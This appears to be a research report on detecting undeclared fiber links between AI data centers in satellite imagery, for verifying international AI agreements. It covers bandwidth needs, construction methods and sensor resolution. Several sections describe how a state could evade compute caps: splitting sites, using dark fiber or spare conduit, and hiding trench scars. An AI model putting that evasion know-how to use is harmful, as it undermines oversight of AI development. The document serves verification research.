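# Detecting New Fiber-Optic Construction in Satellite and Aerial Imagery

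## Why links between AI sites matter and how imagery is compared

Fiber-optic cables carry data as pulses of light through strands of glass. On land, most long cables are buried, and burying them temporarily disturbs the surface. The amount of disturbance depends on whether the crew digs a trench, pulls a blade through the soil or drills. Satellites and aircraft can photograph the disturbance, but it is an open question how reliably they would detect a cable that its builder wanted to hide. That question now has practical importance for people who design agreements about artificial intelligence.

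Training a large AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips working together, so one way to limit training is to limit the places that house the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes data centers that exceed a maximum computing capacity or a limit on networking among the violations that an agreement might need to detect. A cap on single compute sites, meaning data centers or campuses with large numbers of AI chips, looks fairly easy to check because such sites need a great deal of power and cooling. But two sites that each stay just under the cap can, with enough fiber between them, train one model as if they were a single site well over it. An agreement could require its parties to report such links, and a link that a party fails to report is called an undeclared route.

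Nobody appears to have published a trial in which one team lays fiber across country and another tries to find it in imagery. The evidence on fiber is mostly indirect and comes from related subjects, such as pipeline patrols and the regrowth of plants over old trenches, plus some cases in which analysts found a buried cable. None of it applies perfectly to fiber. For example, a large pipeline needs a much wider trench.

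### What a link has to carry

The simplest way to split training between sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and uses its share of each batch of training text to calculate how every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) should change. These proposed changes form the gradient. The sites exchange gradients, combine them, update their copies identically and start on the next batch. If the exchange is slow, expensive chips sit idle. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples of models already trained across several data centers.

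Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* contains a detailed design for doing this at a scale of 10 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, proposed the design to address limited electricity supply, not for evasion. Few places can supply 10 GW to one campus, but many gas power plants stand idle for most of the year. The design places 23 data centers in the eastern United States beside gas plants that each have roughly 300 to 800 megawatts (MW) to spare, and connects the data centers with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. If an agreement capped single sites at 1 GW, all 23 would comply, but together they would still work as a 10 GW cluster.

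Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters and a run of 100 days. At that pace the sites finish a batch about every five seconds, and the design allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that even with no overlap between computing and communicating the run grows by at most 5%. Distance uses up little of the quarter-second. Light takes about 5 microseconds to cover a kilometer of fiber, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. The volume of data is what hurts. At 16 bits per parameter, about 1.15 petabits have to cross each link in every exchange:

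72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

The design calls for 6 petabits per second (Pbps) in both directions between neighboring sites, which is 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Standard equipment sends 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second down each pair of strands, or 51.2 terabits per second (Tbps) in all, so 6 Pbps takes about 120 pairs. Those 240 strands fit inside one 288-strand cable, the size Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates, so one cable in one trench could connect a 10 GW cluster.

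The network would also be cheap relative to the data centers. Epoch AI assumes that underground installation costs about $53,000 per km, a median from an industry survey, and adds $6,700 per km for the cable. The whole ring comes to roughly $290 million, and switches for the 23 sites add $120 million. Building the data centers would cost around $90 billion, excluding chips, so the network would add less than 1% even if it cost twice Epoch AI's estimate. That will not deter anyone who can afford the sites. Epoch AI does expect permits for construction across state lines to be complicated, but a government building secretly on its own territory can issue its own permits.

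### Microsoft's network and the meaning of a fiber mile

Companies already build such networks openly. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta, which began operating in October 2025, works together with a sister site in Wisconsin over dedicated fiber. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company spread the work over distant sites because of land and power. It laid some new cables and repurposed others it had acquired years before. An analyst watching for fresh digging between the two sites would therefore have seen only part of the link appear.

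Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, a trade-press account, adds that Microsoft keeps its long routes as straight as is feasible to cut delay. If everyone did so, a search between two known sites could concentrate on a fairly narrow corridor. But Epoch AI's arithmetic suggests that a party with something to hide could take a long detour, since an extra 1,000 km of fiber adds 5 milliseconds to an exchange that may take 250.

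Microsoft also gives the size of its network, as 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber. Read as distance, that is nearly five times around the Earth, and a reader could be forgiven for imagining an enormous construction project in plain view. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* has the more exact wording: "over 120,000 new fiber miles". A fiber mile is a mile of one glass strand. A route mile is a mile of path on the ground, however many strands run along it. A cable with 432 strands holds 432 fiber miles in every route mile, so

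120,000 fiber miles ÷ 432 strands ≈ 278 route miles.

The route length depends on how many strands the cable has. With 288 strands it would be about 417 miles, and with 864 about 139. Microsoft does not give a strand count in either account, and "new" could include older cable that was new only to this network, which would mean even less digging. Wisconsin and Atlanta are more than 600 miles apart, so 278 miles of trench would not join them even if all of it lay on the direct line. Route miles are a better starting point for estimating how much construction a satellite could have seen than the fiber miles companies like to announce.

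### Linking sites without digging

Joining two sites may not require a new cable. Kryś and colleagues note that the United States already has large amounts of unused cable in the ground, known as dark fiber because no light runs through it. Companies can train AI models across it by adding equipment at the ends. One such link is already on sale. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that WhiteFiber runs two data centers 83 km apart as a single cluster over 12 strands of dark fiber from the network operator Zayo. WEKA, which supplies the storage, gives the link's bandwidth as 136 Tbps on its page *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026).

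That is about 1/44 of the bandwidth Epoch AI's design requires, but Epoch AI chose an extreme model to stress-test the idea. The largest model whose training details it knew of, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, has 2 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, its gradient is 32 terabits, which a 136 Tbps link could transfer in about a quarter of a second if the quoted bandwidth is available in each direction. A dozen strands in someone else's existing cable may therefore be enough to split a large training run between two sites, without any new trenching between them that a satellite could detect.

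Newer training methods reduce the bandwidth needed much further because the sites communicate rarely. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the accumulated change. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that this cuts bandwidth 500-fold for a small loss in quality, though the loss grows with the number of participants, and going from one to eight is like giving up a third of the computing power. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) dropped the requirement that sites keep in step and found that models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of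 the United States on 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a rate that Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) describes as relatively achievable over existing connections between facilities. A month earlier, the developers of *Covenant-72B* (2026) reported training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) says this involved about 20 participants with eight chips each, and calls the result perhaps a bit old-fashioned for 2026. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-trained runs used about a thousandth of the computing used for frontier models. It attributed this mainly to the difficulty of gathering enough chips and was optimistic about bandwidth, but a state with 20 large sites already has the chips. A 500-fold saving would reduce the 6 Pbps link to 12 Tbps, less than a quarter of what one pair of strands carries in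 Epoch AI's design, though no public result shows these methods working at that size.

A search for new cable can therefore catch only a violator that wants its sites tightly synchronized on a very large model and either cannot find enough spare strands in existing cables or does not trust the owners of those cables to keep quiet. The better low-communication methods scale, the fewer such violators there will be, and the trend in 2026 is toward better scaling, which makes satellite searches less useful.

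### Why verifiers may prefer to count chips

These developments also worry people who write about verification because developers might be able to train dangerous models across clusters that each hold a valid permit. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would then need further monitoring or restrictions. Possible responses include a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters and a lower limit on their size. Internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, though competent adversaries might disguise them, and intelligence agencies could search for the operations directly.

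Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that verifiers should put more weight on tracking chips than on hunting for hidden data centers, mainly because small data centers are hard to spot. A state that wants the computing power of 100,000 H100s, an NVIDIA chip of that period, could split them among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, comparable to 5,500 American homes, and would not stand out, since by their figures some 500 data centers worldwide already exceed 10 MW. A state bent on cheating could afford the split even if it made training 30% more expensive. Chips also do more work per watt every year (about 1.6 times more, on the estimate they use), so the same amount of computing needs less and less power.

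They also argue that chips are closer than data centers to what an agreement regulates. More than 80% of data center electricity at the time went to work other than AI, and some data centers house classified government networks that no state would willingly open. Chips, by contrast, come from a narrow supply chain, with fewer than 20 fabrication plants to watch.

I think the size argument is the one that bites hardest on fiber.

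If twenty clusters are hidden, an analyst has no endpoints to search between, and the clusters could well communicate over existing fiber. Scher and Thiergart still see some value in overhead observation. They think agreements would benefit from monitoring both data center construction and chips, with chips the more reliable target. Chip tracking also has limits, since it must start with a full count of the chips already in circulation, and smuggling can defeat it.

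Imagery still has a narrower use. If a verifier already knows where the sites are, because a party declared them or because they are too big to hide, imagery might show whether someone has begun to connect them. It doesn't require permission from the country being observed. Inspectors at the sites could do better. Scher and Thiergart also discuss limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips to a level that is enough to run a trained model but too low to train one across sites. Such a limit works on both old and new cable. Imagery of the route is therefore most useful where inspectors cannot get in.

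### How imagery is compared

National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, used to check that others comply with an agreement. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any method that works with little or no access granted by the suspected country, including whistleblowers and customs data. Their examples of what satellites can detect come from buildings, such as cooling units and waste heat. A buried fiber cable has neither, so analysts have to look for traces of its installation.

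Optical imagery records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear view. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Ground sample distance (GSD) is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A strip of bare soil 6 meters wide spans two pixels at a GSD of 3 meters and twenty at 30 centimeters. Revisit time is the time between opportunities to image the same place, though cloud may block an optical satellite's view on any given pass.

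A single image is seldom enough to identify new construction, because a pale line across a field could be a new trench or a track that farmers have used for decades. Change detection means comparing images of the same place from different dates, by eye or with software, to find what changed. If the line is missing in May and present in July, something happened in between, but the comparison doesn't show what was put in the ground.

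Recall is the share of real events that a search finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. Suppose crews lay ten cables in a region in a year, and software raises 200 alarms, eight of which are correct, each for a different cable. Recall is 80%, but precision is only 4%, and somebody has to check 192 false alarms caused by drains, farm tracks and water mains. Lowering the sensitivity would reduce the number of false alarms, but the software would usually miss more cables.

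## Construction records: what each way of laying fiber leaves on the ground

The best public descriptions of how crews bury long-distance fiber come from the environmental assessments that American agencies prepare before they let a company dig across federal land. To predict harm to plants, wildlife and archaeological sites, the agencies describe trench widths, machinery, parking areas and reseeding in great detail. Their figures are plans made before construction, and often upper limits, rather than measurements of a finished line.

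### The line from Prineville to Reno

Zayo, the company that supplies WhiteFiber's dark fiber, recently built a route from Reno, Nevada, through Prineville in central Oregon to Umatilla on the Oregon–Washington border. According to Converge Digest's *Zayo to open dark fiber route via Prineville, OR* (2018), the company planned about 600 miles of cable, all underground, with a "webscale customer" as its anchor. Telecom Ramblings' *Zayo Finishes Inland Route to Pacific Northwest* (2025) gives the finished length as 622 miles, with 13 amplifier sites, and links the project's scale to AI's demand for bandwidth. The route is fairly close to the kind of link that would be a concern under an AI agreement, except that Zayo built it openly.

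The most detailed account is the Bureau of Land Management's *Zayo Prineville–Reno Fiber-Optic Project Environmental Assessment* (2022), which covers the 93 miles of the route that cross land the Bureau manages. Zayo proposed to bury a bundle of three plastic pipes, called conduit, in a single furrow or trench about three feet deep. Each pipe is 1.25 inches across, and builders usually put the cable in afterwards. Some stretches would get as many as six pipes, but the Bureau expected the footprint to stay the same. An analyst can therefore learn little from a trench about how much data the line can carry.

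For most of the route, the pipes would run 5 to 8 feet from the edge of the pavement or gravel, inside the right-of-way, the strip of land reserved for the road. Trucks would need no new access roads, and the Bureau expected no tree cutting outside the right-of-way. An analyst would look for a fresh line in ground that road crews had already graded and driven over, and might well disturb again for other work.

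The Bureau expected construction to take about ten months, but the line went in piece by piece. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that awarded Zayo a grant for the project, reviewed it in June 2023 or later. Its *Finding of No Significant Impact* reports that Zayo had by then built large portions in Oregon and Nevada, but only one amplifier hut in California, where it was waiting for approval from the state's utilities commission. Satellite images from that time would have shown, at best, parts of the route in Oregon and Nevada, with the California section between them missing.

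### Trenching and plowing

Open trenching is the most familiar method. An excavator digs a ditch, the crew lays conduit in it, and a machine pushes the soil back and packs it down. On the Zayo line, the ditch would be 12 inches (30 cm) wide and 36 inches deep. In rocky ground, the crew would fit the excavator with a rock hammer or use a rock saw. The Bureau of Land Management expected much of the route to need trenching.

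A trenching crew can be small. For a line to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Construction and Operation of a Second Fiber Optic Line* (2020) lists two workers, a tamper for packing the soil, and either a backhoe or a chain trencher, which cuts the ditch with a toothed chain. The ditch would be 8 to 10 inches wide.

The Los Alamos trench would also be open only briefly, because the crew would fill it as the digging moved forward. California, which is planning a state-owned network along about 10,000 miles of highway, expects each crew to have no more than 1,000 feet of trench open at a time and to fill it by the end of the day. The NTIA describes crews on the Zayo line filling the trench immediately. A satellite image of any given spot during the project will almost always show ground that the crew has not yet reached or has already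 filled in. The analyst therefore has to recognize loose soil, wheel tracks and perhaps some parked machines.

Plowing lays conduit without digging a ditch. A tractor pulls a vibrating blade that splits the soil, and the conduit slides down a chute behind the blade into the furrow. The furrow is so narrow that the soil falls back over it, "leaving essentially no exposed dirt," according to the Bureau of Land Management. The cut is 4 inches (10 cm) wide in California's plans. Plowing needs soil fairly free of rock, so Zayo could not count on it for the whole route.

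Plowing can disturb the ground much more than that. In 1999 IXC Communications planned a 611-mile line from Denver to Salt Lake City, most of it in Wyoming, and expected to plow most of the way. The Bureau of Land Management's *Environmental Assessment, Decision Record, and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1999) describes bulldozers burying six conduits at once, 3 to 4 feet down. A bulldozer would first scrape off the vegetation in shrubland, and another would rip open hard ground ahead of the plow. Afterward, a tracked bulldozer would drive back and forth over the line until no ridge remained. The Bureau estimated that the work would directly disturb a strip averaging 15 feet (4.6 m) wide.

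Most of that width comes from the machines and the preparation of the ground, since the furrow itself is narrow. How much disturbance is visible therefore depends heavily on the soil and plants along the route. In grassland the IXC crews would not have to scrape the surface, and a plow crossing a firm, grassy road verge could leave much less to see than one crossing sagebrush.

Each IXC crew would have about 15 workers and at most 19 vehicles, not counting drilling equipment. Only the four pickups and two fuel trucks would come and go every day. The bulldozers and backhoes would stay at the work site. This cluster of machines would move along a line from week to week and might be easier to recognize than the furrow behind it.

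### Drilling and microtrenching

Horizontal directional drilling (HDD), also called directional boring, leaves most of the surface undisturbed. A rig drills a pilot hole down from one side of an obstacle, steers it underneath and brings it up on the other side. The crew then attaches a wider cutting tool and the conduit to the far end of the drill pipe and pulls both back through the hole. Drilling fluid, commonly water mixed with bentonite clay, lubricates the bit and carries away the cuttings.

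Builders drill mainly to get past streams, paved roads, railroads and protected places. The Bureau of Land Management counted 426 places on the Zayo line between Fort Rock, Oregon, and Reno where the conduit would cross over or under a culvert. Bores on that line would start and end at least 50 to 75 feet from the obstacle, with a pit of about 6 square feet at each end. IXC planned to drill about 60 of its 611 miles.

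Builders can bore much more than that. At Los Alamos, where rock and archaeological sites made digging difficult, the National Nuclear Security Administration allowed crews to choose between trenching and boring as they went. Bored sections would need a pit about every 700 feet, each 2 to 3 feet wide and 4 to 6 feet long. The seven or eight pits in a mile would cover less than 150 square feet in total, compared with 105,600 square feet for a strip 20 feet wide.

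This comparison somewhat understates the area disturbed by drilling, because the crew also needs room to work. The Bureau of Land Management allowed IXC up to 40 by 40 feet at each pit. With pits 700 feet apart, that adds up to about 12,000 square feet per mile, a ninth of the area of the continuous strip. The disturbed patches are also separate, so there is no long line to follow. California allows for larger work areas, from 100 by 50 feet for short bores to 150 by 100 feet for long ones.

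The boring crew at Los Alamos would have eight people, a drill rig, two water trucks making several trips a day and a vacuum unit on a trailer. If the fluid pressure gets too high, it can crack the ground and push drilling mud to the surface, which crews call a frac-out. The Bureau required Zayo to plan for such leaks.

Drilling is slower than plowing, but its speed doesn't rule it out for a secret route. California expects a crew to complete two or three bores a day, each 500 to 700 feet long, for a total of 1,000 to 2,100 feet. At that pace, ten crews could drill 100 miles in 25 to 53 working days, though difficult ground would take longer.

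In microtrenching, a crew saws a narrow slot in the pavement, lays conduit in it, and fills it with slurry. California allows slots 3 to 6 inches (8 to 15 cm) wide and about two feet (60 cm) deep. A vacuum truck attached to the saw removes the dust and debris, so there is no heap of soil. The only lasting mark is a thin stripe of new material along a road that may have many other patches.

Slots can weaken pavement and get in the way of later repairs, so California permits them only in asphalt shoulders, and only where there is no workable route off the pavement. A government hiding a cable could overrule its own road engineers, but it would still need a paved road for the whole distance or another method for the unpaved stretches.

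### Pace, cleanup and surface fittings

California expects plowing to be the fastest of the four methods, at up to a few miles a day, followed by microtrenching, drilling and finally trenching. An entire project moves more slowly than its plow. IXC planned to finish about 80% of its line in 1999, starting in July and stopping when the weather turned, with five crews working six days a week. If winter held off until the end of November, that comes to

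611 miles × 0.8 ÷ (131 working days × 5 crews) ≈ 0.75 miles per crew per day.

The Los Alamos plan was slower still, allowing 16 to 18 weeks for roughly 11.6 miles underground, or about 700 feet per working day.

A crew may finish with any one spot in a day, while a route of several hundred miles takes months. But the soil can stay bare long after the crew has moved on, giving an analyst much more time to find the strip than to find the machines. The Bureau of Land Management allowed IXC to reseed only in autumn after September 15 or in spring before April 15, so ground that the company plowed in late April could not be reseeded for nearly five months. How fast plants then return depends on rainfall and soil.

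The required cleanup makes construction harder for an analyst to detect. IXC had to restore the original contours wherever its crews had bladed the ground, then spread topsoil and sow a mixture of plants suited to the area. At Los Alamos, crews were to scatter the cleared vegetation back over the bare soil, and the line was to be inspected monthly for four months for sunken trenches and pits. The agencies required this to protect the land, but a builder trying to hide a line would want much the same cleanup, although it might not wait for the right season to start.

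Construction leaves a few fittings in place, including vaults, which are buried boxes with lids at the surface where workers can reach the cable and join lengths of it. The Zayo plan called for vaults measuring 3 by 4 feet every 2,500 to 3,500 feet. Los Alamos would have round ones, 5 feet across, about every 4,900 feet. Digging the holes disturbs small patches of ground at regular intervals along the line. California allows its builders to bury vaults completely, so some may have no lid at the surface.

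Signals in fiber weaken with distance, so long routes also need amplifiers. IXC planned nine amplifier stations and two signal regeneration stations, about 50 miles apart. Each would have a 1,200-square-foot building on a 200-by-200-foot plot, with a short access road and a power line, so building one would disturb about an acre. California's huts are far smaller, 12 by 16 feet inside a fence of about 29 by 32 feet. Stations and huts are the most conspicuous parts of the job, but a link shorter than 50 miles might not need any.

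Cable owners normally also put up signs to keep people from accidentally digging through the line. Zayo planned one about every 500 feet, and IXC planned 4-foot posts every 800 to 1,000 feet. An undeclared route would presumably have none, but a legitimate route can lack them too. The National Nuclear Security Administration's contractor would use plastic balls that workers can find with a radio locator, which makes above-ground markers unnecessary.

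### How wide the disturbed strip is

The disturbed strip, which is all the ground that machines scrape, drive over or cover with soil, matters more to an analyst than the cut itself. For the Zayo line, the NTIA expects plowing and trenching to directly disturb a strip at most 18 inches (46 cm) wide. The Bureau of Land Management assumes a construction corridor 20 feet (6.1 m) wide, about 13 times that width, and says that crews would disturb about 230 acres of its land.

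Both figures can be right because they measure different areas. The NTIA's width covers only ground that the blade or bucket enters, which is what matters for buried archaeological remains. The Bureau counts everywhere the machines might go. It multiplies the length of the line by 20 feet to get 226 acres, which it rounds up to 230. The Bureau expects the plow to leave almost no bare soil, so reading "230 acres disturbed" as bare soil would badly overestimate what a satellite could see.

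The strip visible in an image is probably between the two widths, depending on how much the tracks disturb the surface. Heavy machines may leave hardly any trace on a gravel shoulder, but they could mark most of the corridor on soft ground or brush.

The figure is even larger for a line in Socorro County, New Mexico. White Sands Missile Range's *Draft Finding of No Significant Impact* (2022) gives an expected disturbance of 22.5 acres for 31,966 feet of cable, an average width of 31 feet (9.4 m). The right-of-way is only 20 feet wide and would account for 14.7 acres. A large equipment yard could explain the difference, but the part of the line on the missile range also averages about 30 feet, with 12 acres for 17,190 feet. It seems more likely that the planners assumed a 30-foot strip throughout.

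The stretch across the missile range will connect two homes and one communication site, yet its planned strip is twice as wide as the average strip for IXC's line between two large cities. The width of a scar therefore does not show how important the cable is. Rural broadband projects like this one could cause many of the false alarms in a search for links between data centers.

IXC's 15 feet is probably the most useful of these numbers for judging what a sensor might detect, because the Bureau of Land Management separated the ground that tracked machines would directly disturb from the 40-foot right-of-way around it. The figure is still a forecast, so finding out how visible a strip was would require comparing images of the finished line with records of where and when the crews worked.

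These projects also all cross the western United States, where much of the land is dry and open, and their owners had to satisfy regulators who wanted little damage. Elsewhere, a straight route through dense forest would require cutting down trees, which could leave a far more obvious line. A careful builder might also leave less visible disturbance than the American plans describe by choosing soft soil and a road with a wide verge.

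The table collects the planned figures. Blank cells mean that the plans give no separate value for that method.

| Method | Project | Cut, width × depth (inches) | Strip or work area (feet) | Pace or time open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trenching | Zayo | 12 × 36 | Corridor 20 wide | About 10 months for the project, all methods | Bureau of Land Management, 2022 |
| Open trenching | Los Alamos | 8–10 × at least 36 | | 16–18 weeks for about 11.6 miles, including boring | National Nuclear Security Administration |
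| Open trenching | Denver–Salt Lake City | 8–12 × 48 | Within a right-of-way 40 wide | About 0.75 miles per crew per day, all methods (calculated) | Bureau of Land Management, 1999 |
| Open trenching | California highways | 6–12 × 46–50 | Corridor about 20 wide | Up to 1,000 feet open per crew, filled daily | State specification |
| Trenching or plowing | Zayo | At most 18 × 42 | | Trench filled immediately | NTIA |
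| Plowing | Denver–Salt Lake City | Depth 36–48 | 15 wide on average | As above | Bureau of Land Management, 1999 |
| Plowing | California highways | 4 × at least 42 | Corridor usually 20 wide | Up to a few miles per day | State specification |
| HDD | Los Alamos | 3-inch bore, at least 36 deep | Pits 2–3 × 4–6, about every 700 | As above | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| HDD | Denver–Salt Lake City | At least 72 below streambeds | Up to 40 × 40 at each pit | | Bureau of Land Management, 1999 |
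| HDD | California highways | 8-inch bore, usually 48–72 deep | 100 × 50 to 150 × 100 at each end | 1,000–2,100 feet per day | State specification |
| Microtrenching | California highways | 3–6 × 24–26 | Corridor about 20 wide, on the road | Faster than HDD, slower than plowing | State specification |
| Burial, method not separated | Socorro County | | 31 wide on average (calculated) | | White Sands Missile Range |

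### Laying fiber without digging

The easiest way to avoid leaving these marks is to run new cable through empty conduit that is already buried. IXC planned to bury six pipes and put a cable in only one, keeping the other five for later. To add a cable, workers open the access points and either pull it through with a winch or attach it to a small plug and push the plug through with compressed air. At Los Alamos that job would take six people, a pickup, a truck carrying a reel of cable and another carrying the machine that blows it in. From above, they might look like a maintenance crew.

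A party to an agreement could therefore have dug its trenches years before it broke the rules, or dug them openly for another purpose. The Bureau of Land Management describes the goal of the Zayo line as better rural broadband, and the same trench also serves the large customer that anchored the project. An analyst who found every new trench in a country would still not know which cables someone later pulled through the spare pipes.

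Existing structures can carry fiber too. In Zayo's plan, conduit would hang from bridges at 42 crossings between Fort Rock and Reno. The NTIA reports that Zayo also considered putting cable on poles but rejected the idea as more visible, more exposed to storms and vandals, and more expensive to maintain. The objection about visibility applies mostly to new poles, because cable on existing poles would add very little to what is already visible.

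High-voltage power lines are a better option over long distances. Most have a shield wire along the top that protects them from lightning. Utilities can replace it with optical ground wire, which does the same job and has glass fibers inside. The National Nuclear Security Administration planned to do this for the middle of the Los Alamos route. A helicopter would fly from tower to tower, moving the old wire onto pulleys, and ground crews would then use the old wire to pull the new one into place. They would work from 12 sites of about 50 by 200 feet each, less than 3 acres in all, and most towers would need no changes.

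The exception was White Rock Canyon, where the cable had to span 1.1 miles and the towers from 1965 could not hold the extra weight. The plan there called for four new steel poles, each about 80 feet tall, with a crane, concrete trucks and a staging area of 200 by 200 feet for every pole. That work would be much more likely to show up in satellite imagery than work on the rest of the aerial section. Where the existing towers are strong enough, the only visible activity is a helicopter, some trucks and a few temporary work sites, and power companies also replace old shield wires for reasons unrelated to fiber.

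## Optics and radar: how narrow a disturbance a sensor can show

The construction plans give widths from 8 cm, for the narrowest slot California allows in pavement, to 4.6 m, for the strip IXC's bulldozers would disturb. A satellite image with a GSD of 3 m has pixels somewhat narrower than the strip and far wider than the slot. It may show both, because a line narrower than a pixel can still change the pixel's brightness.

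### Lines narrower than a pixel

A pixel records the average light from all the ground inside it. If a trench crosses the pixel and the fresh soil is brighter than the grass around it, the average rises a little. The size of the rise depends on how much of the pixel the line covers and on the contrast, which here means the difference in brightness between the line and its surroundings, as a fraction of the surroundings' brightness:

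change in pixel brightness = (line width ÷ GSD) × contrast

Suppose the contrast is 0.15, so the soil is 15% brighter than the grass. A slot 0.3 m wide, the width of Zayo's planned trench, covers a tenth of a 3 m pixel and brightens it by 1.5%. A strip 4.6 m wide can fill the pixel and brighten it by the full 15%. Even if the strip is centered on the boundary between two pixels, it covers about three quarters of each.

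| Width of line | 3 m pixel | 30 cm pixel | 7.5 cm pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm (very narrow pavement slot) | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 10 cm (plow furrow) | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 30 cm (trench) | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4.6 m (disturbed strip) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The sharpest commercial satellites typically have 30 cm pixels, and aerial surveys can supply 7.5 cm pixels. The 5 cm slot covers 17% of the satellite pixel and 67% of the aerial one. Finer pixels greatly improve the contrast of slots and furrows but add almost nothing for the wide strip, which already shows its full contrast with 3 m pixels.

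Noise, the random variation that every camera adds, can hide these changes. If noise shifts each pixel by about 1% in each of two images, it shifts the difference between them by about 1.4%, which makes the trench's 1.5% change hard to distinguish in any single pixel. But the trench continues across many pixels, so averaging along it reduces the random noise and preserves the change. Averaging 100 pixels, or 300 m of trench, cuts the noise tenfold to 0.14% and leaves the 1.5% intact. The eye does something similar when it picks out a faint straight line in a grainy photograph.

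Registration error, a misalignment between the two images, is harder to average away. If the second image sits 0.3 m to one side of the first, every existing edge produces a false change. At a road edge with a contrast of 0.3, the same formula gives

(0.3 m ÷ 3 m) × 0.3 = 0.03,

or twice the change from the trench. The false change also runs continuously along the road, so averaging preserves it. Most of Zayo's conduit would lie so close to the road surface that the trench and the road edge would often share a 3 m pixel. Road verges are convenient for builders, and they are also where small alignment errors do the most harm.

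### When the contrast disappears

The contrast of 0.15 in these examples is an assumption, and the contrast of real soil varies. For *Characterizing optical properties of disturbed surface signatures*, Hibbitts, Staszewski and colleagues buried plastic pails in hard-packed bare earth in Maryland in the summer of 2010 to imitate roadside bombs. They filled the holes, smoothed the surface with shovels and photographed it from about 20 feet away over two days, then again nearly two weeks later. The holes were 21 to 25 inches across.

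On the first day the disturbed soil stood out because it had come from below the surface and was damper than the soil on top. About a tenth of an inch of rain fell that night. The next day the ground looked dry in ordinary photographs, but the disturbed patch was still clearly darker in shortwave infrared (roughly 1.5 to 1.7 micrometers), which water absorbs strongly. Once the soil had dried thoroughly, the patch was hard to see in either kind of image.

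The team used a small patch and cameras much closer than any satellite, so its results are limited evidence of how far away a trench would remain visible, but they do show how quickly contrast can change. Hibbitts and colleagues also note that disturbed soil can go from darker than its surroundings to lighter, or the reverse. At some point during that change, the two are equally bright, and a finer GSD will not make the line visible.

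Shadows can make a line of disturbed soil easier or harder to see. Rough soil casts many tiny shadows, which Hibbitts and colleagues found easiest to see when the sun was in front of the camera and much harder when it was behind. A ridge 10 cm high over a filled trench casts a shadow about 27 cm wide when the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon, but IXC planned to leave no ridge. The shadow of a building or a row of trees dims both the line and its surroundings, leaving less light to tell them apart.

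Tree cover hides the ground unless the crew cuts a path through it. Turned soil in a grassy verge differs from the grass in both color and brightness, but a trench is harder to see in a freshly plowed field because the soil on both sides is also turned.

### Finding a line and identifying a cable

American imagery analysts grade images from 0 to 9 on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS). Each level lists tasks an analyst should be able to do with an image of that quality. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* reproduces versions from the 1990s for several kinds of sensor, with a range of ground resolved distance for each level. Ground resolved distance is roughly the smallest separation at which two objects still look distinct, and it is usually larger than the GSD.

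The 1992 radar scale includes a task very close to finding a new fiber line. At level 4, with a ground resolved distance of 1.2 to 2.5 m, an analyst should be able to "detect recent cable scars between facilities or command posts." Military analysts evidently thought a moderately sharp radar image could show fresh cable trenches. But the task is limited to recent scars, and the wording implies that the analyst knows which facilities they might connect. A NIIRS level also doesn't measure recall, so analysts could still miss many of the scars in an image sharp enough to show them.

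For civilian tasks, the IRARS Committee's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* gives finer ratings, which the committee derived statistically from analysts' evaluations. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. Several of the tasks resemble parts of a fiber job:

| Task in the civil guide | NIIRS | Ground resolved distance at that level | Similar feature in fiber work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trail clearing in forest | 3.1 | 2.5–4.5 m | Route cut through trees |
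| Detect truck tracks through grass | 4.3 | 1.2–2.5 m | Machines crossing a verge |
| Detect vehicle tracks through freshly plowed fields | 4.8 | 1.2–2.5 m | Machines crossing farmland |
| Identify painted lines on pavement | 5.1 | 0.75–1.2 m | Slot of similar width, with less contrast |
| Identify bulldozers and backhoes by type | 5.2 | 0.75–1.2 m | Construction crew |
| Detect ditches less than 1 m wide | 5.3 | 0.75–1.2 m | Open trench |
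| Identify a manhole cover | 7.1 | 0.20–0.40 m | Vault lid |
| Detect drip-irrigation tubing about 1 inch wide | 8.5 | 0.10–0.20 m | Conduit before burial |

The painted lines are a useful check on the mixing formula. A road marking is commonly 10 to 15 cm wide, far narrower than the ground resolved distance at level 5, yet analysts can pick it out because white paint reflects several times as much light as asphalt. A microtrench can be just as narrow, but its filling may be only slightly lighter or darker than the road. The ratings also show that bare soil makes a trail harder to detect. Detecting a jeep trail takes an image rated 3.3 in general, 4.1 in scrub brush and 4.5 on bare soil.

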